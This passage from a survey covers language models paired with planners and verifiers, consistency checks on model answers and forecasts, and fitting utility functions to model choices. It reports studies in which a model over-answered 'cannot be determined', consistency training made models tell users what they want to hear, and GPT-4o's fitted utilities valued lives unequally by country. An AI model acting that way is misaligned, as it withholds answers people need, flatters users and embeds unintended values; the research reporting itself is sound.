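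Voting on whole plans is also difficult because a task can have many valid plans, and successful runs may produce different ones. MAKER, the system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, avoided this problem by voting on one move at a time.

### A model that proposes and critics that reject

Kambhampati and colleagues propose LLM-Modulo, a form of generate-and-test in which a large language model (LLM) writes a candidate plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action's preconditions are true when the plan uses it. Soft critics assess qualities such as style or fit with a user's preferences, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model writes another plan. The feedback can range from "try again" to a list of every fault.

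If the hard critics are sound, every plan the system returns is valid for the formal description they use, however poor the model is. The system isn't complete, because it finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a valid one. In tests from 2023, with the validator VAL as critic, models solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds and 70 per cent of tasks in a delivery domain. In Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names, they solved only about 10 per cent because they rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

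When a language model revises its answer after a verifier objects, the content of the objections may matter less than the chance to try again. Göbel and colleagues cite a 2024 study that attributed the gains from such loops mainly to sampling repeated answers and checking them with an external verifier.

Feedback can also come after every action instead of after a complete plan. Göbel and colleagues built a simulator that a language model can use as a tool. The model can list the possible actions, carry one out, get the resulting state, and return to the start. The simulator allows only legal actions and checks whether the goal has been reached, so any plan it confirms is valid, while the model directs the search. The results below are for the 102 Blocksworld tasks, with three minutes for each.

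| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, writing whole plans and retrying | 65 | 44,705 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, using the simulator | 68 | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 87 | none |

A difference of three tasks in a single run could easily be chance. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator helped so little because its feedback confirmed that an action was legal but didn't show whether it brought the goal closer. A classical planner estimates this with its heuristic. They propose adding such an estimate to the feedback, which would test their explanation. Programming agents, by contrast, get failed tests and error messages that point to a fault. The result may not apply to larger models or other domains, because Göbel and colleagues tested only one small model in one domain.

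### Translating the problem for a planner

A language model can instead translate a request into PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. This reduces the work of writing the formal description. The planner guarantees that the plan satisfies the PDDL description, but the plan may still not meet the request if the model translated it incorrectly.

Leaving one rule out of a translation of the blocks problem can lead a planner to a plan that can't be carried out. At the start, C is on A and B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Suppose the translation omits the rule that a block can't be moved while something is on top of it. The planner can then put B on C and move A, which is at the bottom of this tower, onto B. Both goal facts are now true in the description, but C is still on A, so the blocks form an impossible circle. A* would return this two-move plan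 as optimal, and a validator using the same description would accept it.

Translating only the goal is the easiest case. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a finished domain description and 90 goals written by employees of a company that tests video games. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain, and the models were supposed to flag these. The models handled 92 to 96 per cent of the goals correctly, but each wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 that could not be expressed. An earlier prompt, which gave no examples of why a goal might be impossible to express, had led to many more of these errors.

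Laule and colleagues tested the harder task of writing the entire description. Their English texts named the actions but left out the preconditions and effects, which the model had to work out. PDDLCoder could edit its files, check the syntax, run a planner and get comments from the critic, in any order, for up to 50 steps. A separate simulation, which the system could not access, then carried out each plan. The table shows how many of the 106 problems had each outcome. NL2Plan is an older system with a fixed sequence of steps.

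| System and model | No valid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails in the simulation | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder, Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| PDDLCoder, gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| PDDLCoder, Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |
| NL2Plan, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |

A user would notice if the system produced no valid PDDL or no plan. Plans that fail in the simulation are more dangerous, because the planner reports success. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 9 of the 104 plans failed in the simulation, and with Qwen 3.6 the failed plans outnumbered the working ones by more than four to one. A few of these failures may come from another step, in which a language model rewrote the plan in the simulation's format, though that step preserved 98 per cent of plans known to be correct.

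Without any planner, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 79 of the problems by writing a chain of thought and then a plan. This approach did better than NL2Plan, so adding a sound planner can lower the success rate if the translation introduces more errors than the planner prevents. But it failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the problem with the most objects.

### Models that write heuristics and planners

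Translation and LLM-Modulo both call the language model for each new problem. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue that a model should instead help build a solver once, which people can test and then run on many problems without calling the model again. They object to systems that call a language model at every step of a search. These calls are so slow that designers have had to restrict the search severely, so it is no longer sound or complete.

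A heuristic is a good thing for a model to write, because an error in it can't make a plan invalid. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave models a domain's PDDL files with two example tasks and asked for a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal. They requested 25 functions per domain, tried each on small training tasks and kept the best. A standard planner then used it in greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest estimate, regardless of how many actions it took to reach that state. The search takes only legal actions, so every plan it finds is valid, though a bad heuristic can make the search slow or the plan long.

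The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, the largest test task had 488 blocks, while the largest training task had 29. With heuristics from DeepSeek-R1, the planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 using FF, a widely used heuristic based on delete relaxation. A much faster planner written in C++ solved 324 with its best traditional heuristic. Results varied by domain, and in Floortile the generated heuristic solved only 4 tasks, compared with 10 for FF. Generating all the heuristics, including those from the other models tested, cost about $7.

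Training tasks can also provide counterexamples as well as scores. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026), a program checks whether the planner could reach the goal by always moving to a state with a lower heuristic estimate. If it finds a state from which no move lowers the estimate, it sends that state back to the model, which rewrites the heuristic. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 3.4 versions per domain to pass this check on all training tasks. The earlier method always generated 25, even if fewer would have been enough, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the feedback. The check covers only the training tasks and stops after 30 seconds on each, so passing it doesn't prove that a heuristic will work on larger tasks, although the heuristics nearly always did.

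Models can write other parts of a planner, but errors in those parts do more damage. If a model makes a mistake in the function that computes which states can follow another, the planner searches the wrong state space, just as it would with a wrong PDDL file. Katz and colleagues also discuss programs that produce a plan for any task in a domain without searching. These can be very fast, but developers can only test them on examples, and in some domains the model proposed a wrong strategy.

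### Proofs that Lean checks

A* requires an admissible heuristic to guarantee a shortest plan. A proof can show that a heuristic is admissible in every task of a domain, which tests on examples can't do. Lean is a programming language in which people or programs write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions.

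Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with Lean and AlphaZero's reinforcement-learning algorithm. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), the developers first had about 80 million mathematical statements automatically translated into Lean. The system then learned by trying to prove them. The language model suggests how to proceed and Lean checks the proofs, so training can reward valid proofs instead of merely correct final answers. Together with AlphaGeometry, a program for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a score of 28 out of 42 points, one below the threshold for a gold medal. OpenAI's model later solved the unit distance problem without Lean.

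Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, used Lean to guarantee shortest plans. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic for each domain and a proof that it is admissible. The proof shows that the heuristic is zero at every goal state and that, for every action a from state s to state s′,

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′)

where c(a) is the cost of the action. So no action can lower the estimate by more than it costs. Since the estimate must fall to zero along any plan, it can't be higher than the cost of the plan.

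In Miconic, the lift domain, each move, boarding or exit counts as one action. GPT-5.6 Sol's heuristic is

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R the number in the lift, and F the number of different floors the lift still has to visit, not counting the one where it is. Suppose the lift is on floor 2 with one passenger bound for floor 3, and another passenger is waiting on floor 1 to go to floor 3. Then h = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The shortest plan also has five actions: go to floor 1, let the passenger board, go to floor 3, and let each passenger out.

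A separate program checked the model's work instead of relying on its report of success. The program rebuilt everything, rejected any shortcut that skips part of a proof, and used Lean to check the rest. LeanPlan then found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. In three new domains, which could not have been in the model's training data, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. The guarantee covers the plans that LeanPlan returns, but not a conclusion that a task has no plan.

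### What a verifier cannot check

A verifier checks an answer against a formal statement. It can't show that the statement expresses what someone wanted, because that exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head. VAL would accept the circular tower of blocks, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A formula copied from a textbook can have a different meaning in Lean, where 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers.

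Even experts' formal descriptions contain such errors. The proofs in LeanPlan rest on assumptions about a domain, such as that no block has two others directly on top of it. The program tests these assumptions before it searches. One test exposed a mistake in a Floortile task from the 2023 planning competition. The initial state listed a tile as free although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could move onto the same tile. The organisers have since corrected the task. Such tests can catch only errors that violate a stated assumption.

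Developers can reduce this risk by simulating plans, having people read the formal description, or asking another model to compare it with the request, as in PDDLCoder. Each of these checks can miss errors. According to Katz and colleagues, most systems that translate into PDDL check only the syntax of the result and rarely look for missing preconditions or unintended effects.

### Whether better models make these systems unnecessary

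Frontier models have weakened the original case for such hybrids. Kambhampati and colleagues based LLM-Modulo on evidence that models could not plan by themselves, including a success rate of about 12 per cent for GPT-4. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without tools, solved slightly more tasks than a leading classical planner. A model that works directly from ordinary language also avoids the errors that translation into a formal language can introduce, and can take account of wishes that PDDL can't express.

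Gemini still failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and the researchers needed a validator to find out which. Running a validator takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to skip it when a task has a formal description, however good the model is.

Katz and colleagues also argue that planning directly with a language model is inefficient, because the model needs far more computation than a planner and starts again with every task. DeepSeek-R1 generated 25 heuristics for one domain for about 77 cents, roughly the cost of five or six attempts by GPT-5 at single planning tasks, and the planner can use the best heuristic on any number of tasks in that domain. This advantage depends on having many tasks of the same kind and a correct description of their domain. For a single request in plain English, building a solver may cost more than it saves.

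Better language models also improve the systems that combine them with solvers. The heuristics from 2025 came without proofs, but in the LeanPlan study GPT-5.6 Sol produced a proof that Lean accepted in each of the 13 domains.

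## Whether a model's answers agree with one another

A verifier checks an answer against a formal statement of the problem. Without such a statement, researchers can still compare a model's answers with each other. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. They can therefore find errors in forecasts of events that have not happened yet.

### Three kinds of consistency

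The word "consistency" can refer to three different properties. Repeat consistency means that a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again. Wording consistency means that it gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning. Logical consistency means that its answers to different questions can all be true together. A model that says Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl and Carl is older than Ann lacks logical consistency, even if it repeats each answer every time and in any wording. (Majority voting is also called "self-consistency", but it only uses repeated answers to one question.)

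None of these properties is the same as accuracy. A model can answer 99 of 100 questions correctly and contradict itself with its one wrong answer. It can also be consistent but wrong. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

Classical systems get their consistency from formal logic. A knowledge base stores statements in a formal language, and a theorem prover derives conclusions from them. Many provers first convert every statement to a standard form. "If it is raining, the ground is wet" and "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining" both become "it is not raining or the ground is wet", so the prover treats them the same way. More generally, a sound and complete prover can derive the same conclusions from any two equivalent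 sets of statements, given enough time.

One contradiction can make a classical knowledge base useless. Suppose it contains both "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open". If the shop is open, then either the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese. Since the shop is not open, the moon must be made of cheese. The same two steps prove any other statement. A language model doesn't apply these rules to everything it has learned, so a contradiction on one subject need not affect its answers on others. But the way it produces text doesn't rule out contradictions.

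### Equivalent questions

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions each. In one family, the first question is whether cats are mammals. A version with two negations, whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, has the same answer, and a version with three has the opposite answer. Models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", and a family counted as consistent only if all five answers were correct.

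GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly, but only 60.3 per cent of the families. GPT-5.4 matched it on the original questions and got 86.6 per cent of the families right. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did best on the families, with 96.9 per cent. Rewording that kept the logical structure reduced accuracy only slightly. GPT-5.4-mini handled 98.7 per cent of the passive-voice versions correctly, but only 72.4 per cent of the contrapositives, which turn "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A".

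The table shows the percentage of consistent families for GPT-5.4, with 50 families in each category.

| Category | Without reasoning | With high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |
| Propositional logic | 86 | 100 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92 | 20 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws (negating "and" and "or") | 100 | 100 |
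| Inference in several steps | 100 | 100 |
| All | 86.6 | 86.6 |

Reasoning mode removed most of the errors with negation, but new errors with quantifiers cancelled the gain. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions. Gu and Chen counted all of these answers as wrong and attribute them to excessive caution. Some of the expected answers may also depend on convention. In modern logic, for example, "all unicorns are white" doesn't imply that any unicorns exist, although in ordinary speech it may seem to. Gu and Chen checked the questions themselves and did not measure whether independent judges agreed on the answers.

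The family score is strict because a model must answer all five questions correctly. If errors were independent, a model that answered 97 per cent of single questions correctly would pass only 86 per cent of families. The score also combines consistency with accuracy, so a model that gave five wrong but compatible answers would fail. The differences between kinds of rewording are therefore more informative than the totals, and they show that GPT-5.4-mini has particular trouble with contrapositives and double negation.

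### Putting people and places in order

Lin and colleagues tested logical consistency with comparisons. For example, they took 20 historical figures and asked who came first in every pair, naming the two people in both orders. Each answer can be drawn as an arrow from the earlier person to the later one. The answers are consistent if all 20 people can be put in a line with every arrow pointing forward, which is impossible if any of the arrows form a loop.

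The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backward in the best line found, divided by the number of pairs. Finding the best possible line is NP-complete, so the researchers used an approximation, which can make a model look less consistent than it is. They applied the same method to places on a map, with separate lines for east–west and north–south.

No model was consistent on every task. For ancient and medieval figures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5 per cent, or about 18 backward arrows for 190 pairs. GPT-4o scored 13.7 per cent, o4-mini 14.7 per cent and Alibaba's small Qwen2-7B 56.1 per cent. GPT-4o did not contradict itself on 20 American cities. The older figures include obscure Latin and Norman poets, so the models probably had to guess many of the dates. A system that guessed each date once and stored it would still have given consistent answers.

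Many errors on the map came from comparing negative longitudes, such as deciding whether −82° or −91° is further east. A model that always got these comparisons backwards would produce a consistent map with east and west swapped. Contradictions arise when it gets them backwards only some of the time.

Error rates also depended on how the prompt presented the facts. GPT-4o made no errors on an invented map when the prompt gave each object's coordinates. When the prompt gave each object's position relative to the previous one, so that the model had to add up a chain of steps, about 72 per cent of its answers were wrong. The reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of about 3 per cent or less on the same task. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may find such tasks trivial, but their study did not include human participants.

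### Larger models with lower scores

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that larger models can be less consistent than smaller ones. They examined the probabilities that pretrained models assign to the next word. A model that accepts "dog" as a continuation of "A Golden Retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". A word's raw probability is low whenever many other words would fit, so the researchers first adjusted it for the number of plausible alternatives.

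Let a be the resulting probability that the model accepts the premise ("dog") and b the probability that it accepts the conclusion ("mammal"). The implication fails only if the model accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion. Treating the two as independent, the researchers calculated the probability that it holds as

1 − a(1 − b).

If a and b are both 0.5, this value is 0.75. A model passes an example if it exceeds that value. The transitivity test has two premises, such as "a Golden Retriever is a dog" and "every dog is a mammal".

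| Model | Implication, examples passed | Transitivity, examples passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 45.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 68.7% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 82.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 64.1% | 56.4% |

Richardson and colleagues warn that these results do not show that larger models are worse reasoners overall. They found that larger models increasingly gave the specific premise a higher probability than the general conclusion. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.5, for example, the implication has a probability of 0.525 and the model fails. A model with no information about dogs that gives both words a probability of 0.1 gets 0.91 and passes, because an implication holds whenever its premise is false. So a small model can score well by giving the premise a low probability.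 People also write "dog" more often than "mammal" after such a phrase, and the adjustment may not fully separate how common a word is from whether the statement is true.

On the other tests, the effect of size varied between model families. Qwen3's score for recognising that something can't belong to two incompatible categories, such as mammal and reptile, rose from 58.2 per cent in its smallest version to 65.9 per cent in its largest. But Llama's score for recognising that a city can't be in two countries fell from 31.5 per cent with 1 billion parameters to 16.1 per cent with 8 billion. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the tests did not let them reason or write an answer.

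### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues drew attention to the reversal curse, the failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B". They trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and found that the models often could not name her when asked who directed it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the "A is B" shorthand is misleading, because the reversed statement must use the inverse relation. For example, "a poodle is a dog" does not imply "a dog is a poodle".

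The failure still occurs under ordinary training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on most facts in both directions, so that they could learn that the relation is reversible, and on the rest in one direction only. After standard next-token training, the models recalled almost none of the one-direction facts in reverse. This result applies to facts a model has to remember from training. Models use information in the prompt more flexibly.

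A different training format partly solves the problem. The researchers preceded each complete sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so the model could use the end of the sentence to predict its beginning. Google's Gemma 3 4B then recalled 45.0 per cent of the reversed facts about invented celebrities, but only 16.7 per cent of those about nonsense words. Accuracy was zero if the training never hid the name the model later had to recall.

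The models' internal activity suggests they stored the two directions as separate entries. The activity for a fact differed greatly from the activity for its reverse, and a simple classifier found no distinctive link between them, though a more complex link remains possible. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also traces the problem to the order of words in training rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. When the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly equal.

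### Betting against a model's probabilities

Probabilities can be inconsistent to different degrees, whereas yes-or-no answers either contradict each other or don't. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. If it priced bets at these probabilities, it would pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. Someone who sold it both bets would receive 1.10 and pay out 1, gaining 0.10 whatever happened. If the two probabilities added up to 0.9, someone could gain the same amount by buying both bets from the model.

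A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book can be made against a set of probabilities exactly when they are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution fits them all. (Inconsistent preferences can expose a decision-maker to similar exploitation.) Testing for coherence doesn't require knowing whether the event happens. A forecaster who gives every yes-or-no question a probability of 0.5 passes the negation test, so coherence alone doesn't make forecasts useful.

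Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks on this principle. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, generated logically related questions, and had models forecast each one separately. To measure a violation, they calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market with logarithmic payments. For probabilities p for an event and q for its negation, it is

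V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

V is zero when p + q = 1. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, V is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. V is more sensitive near 0 and 1. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the sum also differs from 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.057.

They compared these violations with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The table shows six of the ten checks and how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each one on market questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

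| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failed | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
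| Expected evidence | P(A) is the correct average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy best, while the negation check predicted it poorly on news questions. For all ten checks together, the correlation was 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. Part of this correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The study covered only a small group of models from 2024.

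### Fifteen newer models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models estimated the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, given its returns for the previous 60 days. They answered 14 related questions for each stock and day, each in a separate session.

Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked on any combination of the 14 events, rather than checking one logical rule at a time. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave 0.8167 to the range that combines them. Buying a third of a unit of each narrow range and selling a third of a unit of the combined one earns about 0.011 whatever happens. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, which is to raise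 each of the first two probabilities and lower the third by about 0.011.

The average profit was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.002, and highest for Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199. Making Mistral's forecasts coherent would thus have meant changing them by up to 20 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

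*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is more positive, reporting that most models correctly handle prediction markets whose outcomes exclude or contain one another, and calling this ability largely mature. But consistency can depend on the prompt. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero. It rose, in some cases tenfold, when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark. One of the most harmful was that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70 per cent. Such a remark could pull the probabilities of both an event and its negation toward 70 per cent, so that they no longer add up to 100 per cent.

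### Causes and remedies

Random sampling explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency. Across five runs of the stock questions, 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical, but its answers still contradicted each other. Averaging the runs improved coherence only modestly. Andrews and Sarkar measured this for only one model, so sampling may matter more in others.

Separate sessions are a more important cause in this experiment. A model can make its numbers fit when the questions are asked together, but in separate sessions it has to arrive at compatible numbers without access to its other answers. Asking related questions together is therefore an easy remedy, but users have to know in advance which questions are related.

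Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that the underlying cause is training that scores each answer separately. A model can receive a high reward for agreeing with one user and for agreeing with another who holds the opposite view, and no part of the score compares the two answers. They propose training models to maximise

(score for single answers) + λ · (score for agreement between related answers)

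where λ determines how much agreement counts. The first term is necessary because a model could otherwise reach perfect agreement by giving every question the same empty answer. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, so the choice of which answers must agree matters.

Training a model only for accuracy can also make its answers more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks.

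Others correct the answers afterwards. Lin and colleagues removed contradictions by finding an order that agreed with as many of a model's comparisons as possible. When only a few comparisons were wrong, a version of this method recovered nearly the whole true order. When most were unreliable, as with Qwen2-7B, the resulting map of the United States was consistent but looked almost random.

Similarly, correcting probabilities to make them consistent can make an individual forecast worse. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't, the nearest coherent values are 0.55 and 0.45. This change lowers the total squared error of the two forecasts by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. But if the event happens, the forecast that it would happen has become worse, because 0.55 is further from 1 than 0.6 is. When Paleka and colleagues tried this kind of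 correction on GPT-4o-mini, it improved consistency on the checks they used for the correction, but did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, obtained better results by also using the reasons behind the forecasts. GPT-5.1, with web search, first forecast the answers to a question and several related ones. A smaller Qwen model then read all the forecasts with their reasoning and revised them. The researchers had trained it to be accurate and consistent and to stay close to the original forecasts. The table compares this method with others on 1,587 questions published after the Qwen model's release. It shows the change from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

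| Method | Brier score | Errors in totals that should equal 1 | Errors where one event implies another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. The reasoning can show which of two conflicting forecasts rests on better evidence, which the numbers alone can't. Their method handles only three kinds of logical relation, and someone has to specify them for each group of questions. They also found it too slow and expensive for large numbers of related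 forecasts.

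## Whether a model's choices fit one set of preferences

Even with coherent forecasts, a decision-maker has to know how good or bad each outcome would be to decide what to do. Classical AI systems represent this with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. They combine those numbers with probabilities to choose an action.

### Choosing by expected utility

The expected utility of an action a is

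EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the system takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The system takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a delivery van can take the motorway or a back road. Arriving on time has a utility of 10, arriving slightly late 7 and arriving very late 0. The motorway gives the van an 80 per cent chance of being on time and a 20 per cent chance of being very late. The back road always makes it slightly late. The motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the back road's is 7, so the system chooses the motorway.

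When one decision follows another, the value of an action also depends on what the system will do next. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value V of a state s as

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

where R is the immediate reward, s′ stands for the possible next states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the van can first drive past a sign that shows whether the motorway is clear, at a cost of 0.5. If it is clear, the best choice is worth 10, and if it is jammed, the back road is still worth 7. With γ = 1, driving past the sign is worth −0.5 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.9, which is more than 8. The system finds this by working backwards from the last decision. A* deals with the special case in which every action has one certain result, and its heuristic estimates the same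 kind of value, expressed as a remaining cost.

### Axioms and money pumps

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when someone's choices fit this formula. They assumed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
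- Independence: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with A as a prize to the same gamble with B in its place.

They proved that a person who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. Completeness and transitivity alone guarantee only that a finite set of outcomes can be ranked, and the ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Preferences can satisfy all four axioms without being sensible or kind.

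Intransitive preferences can cost a person money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay £1 for each improvement. If they start with C, they will pay a trader £1 to exchange it for B, £1 to exchange B for A, and £1 to exchange A for C. They then have what they started with and are £3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Economists call this a money pump. It works only if the person keeps trading without noticing the pattern.

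The designer of a classical system writes down one utility function, and the system uses it for every decision. If it computes its utilities correctly, it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. The function may be a bad one, but the choices will be coherent. Nobody has written such a function into a language model, so researchers have to test whether any single function fits its choices.

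### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

The best-known test is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Center for AI Safety. The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact, and required them to choose "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also reversed the order of the options.

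They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model chooses x about 84 per cent of the time. When utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the rest, a single ranking describes the choices well.

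The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. Larger models also assigned gambles values closer to the expected utility of their prizes. In small two-step problems, their utilities for intermediate states were closer to the values derived from the final outcomes, as the Bellman equation requires. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic transition probabilities, such as hard work reducing the chance of promotion. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

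Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, some of them unintended. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got this figure by fitting the curve U(N) = a · ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb / a), where Δb is the difference in b. With a difference of 0.23, the rate is about 1.3 when a = 1, but about 10 when a = 0.1. A slight preference between countries can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model's utilities depend only weakly on the number of lives saved.

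### Neutral answers, order and wording

The calculation also depends on making the model choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives from the same countries on two rating scales. It consistently valued the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but its answers ranked the countries on a four-point scale without one. They conclude that the answers largely result from the question format. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny such a preference when asked outright, but they regard the forced choices as evidence of its implicit values. The forced choices show a tendency, but they do not show that the model would act on it when it could treat the lives as equal.

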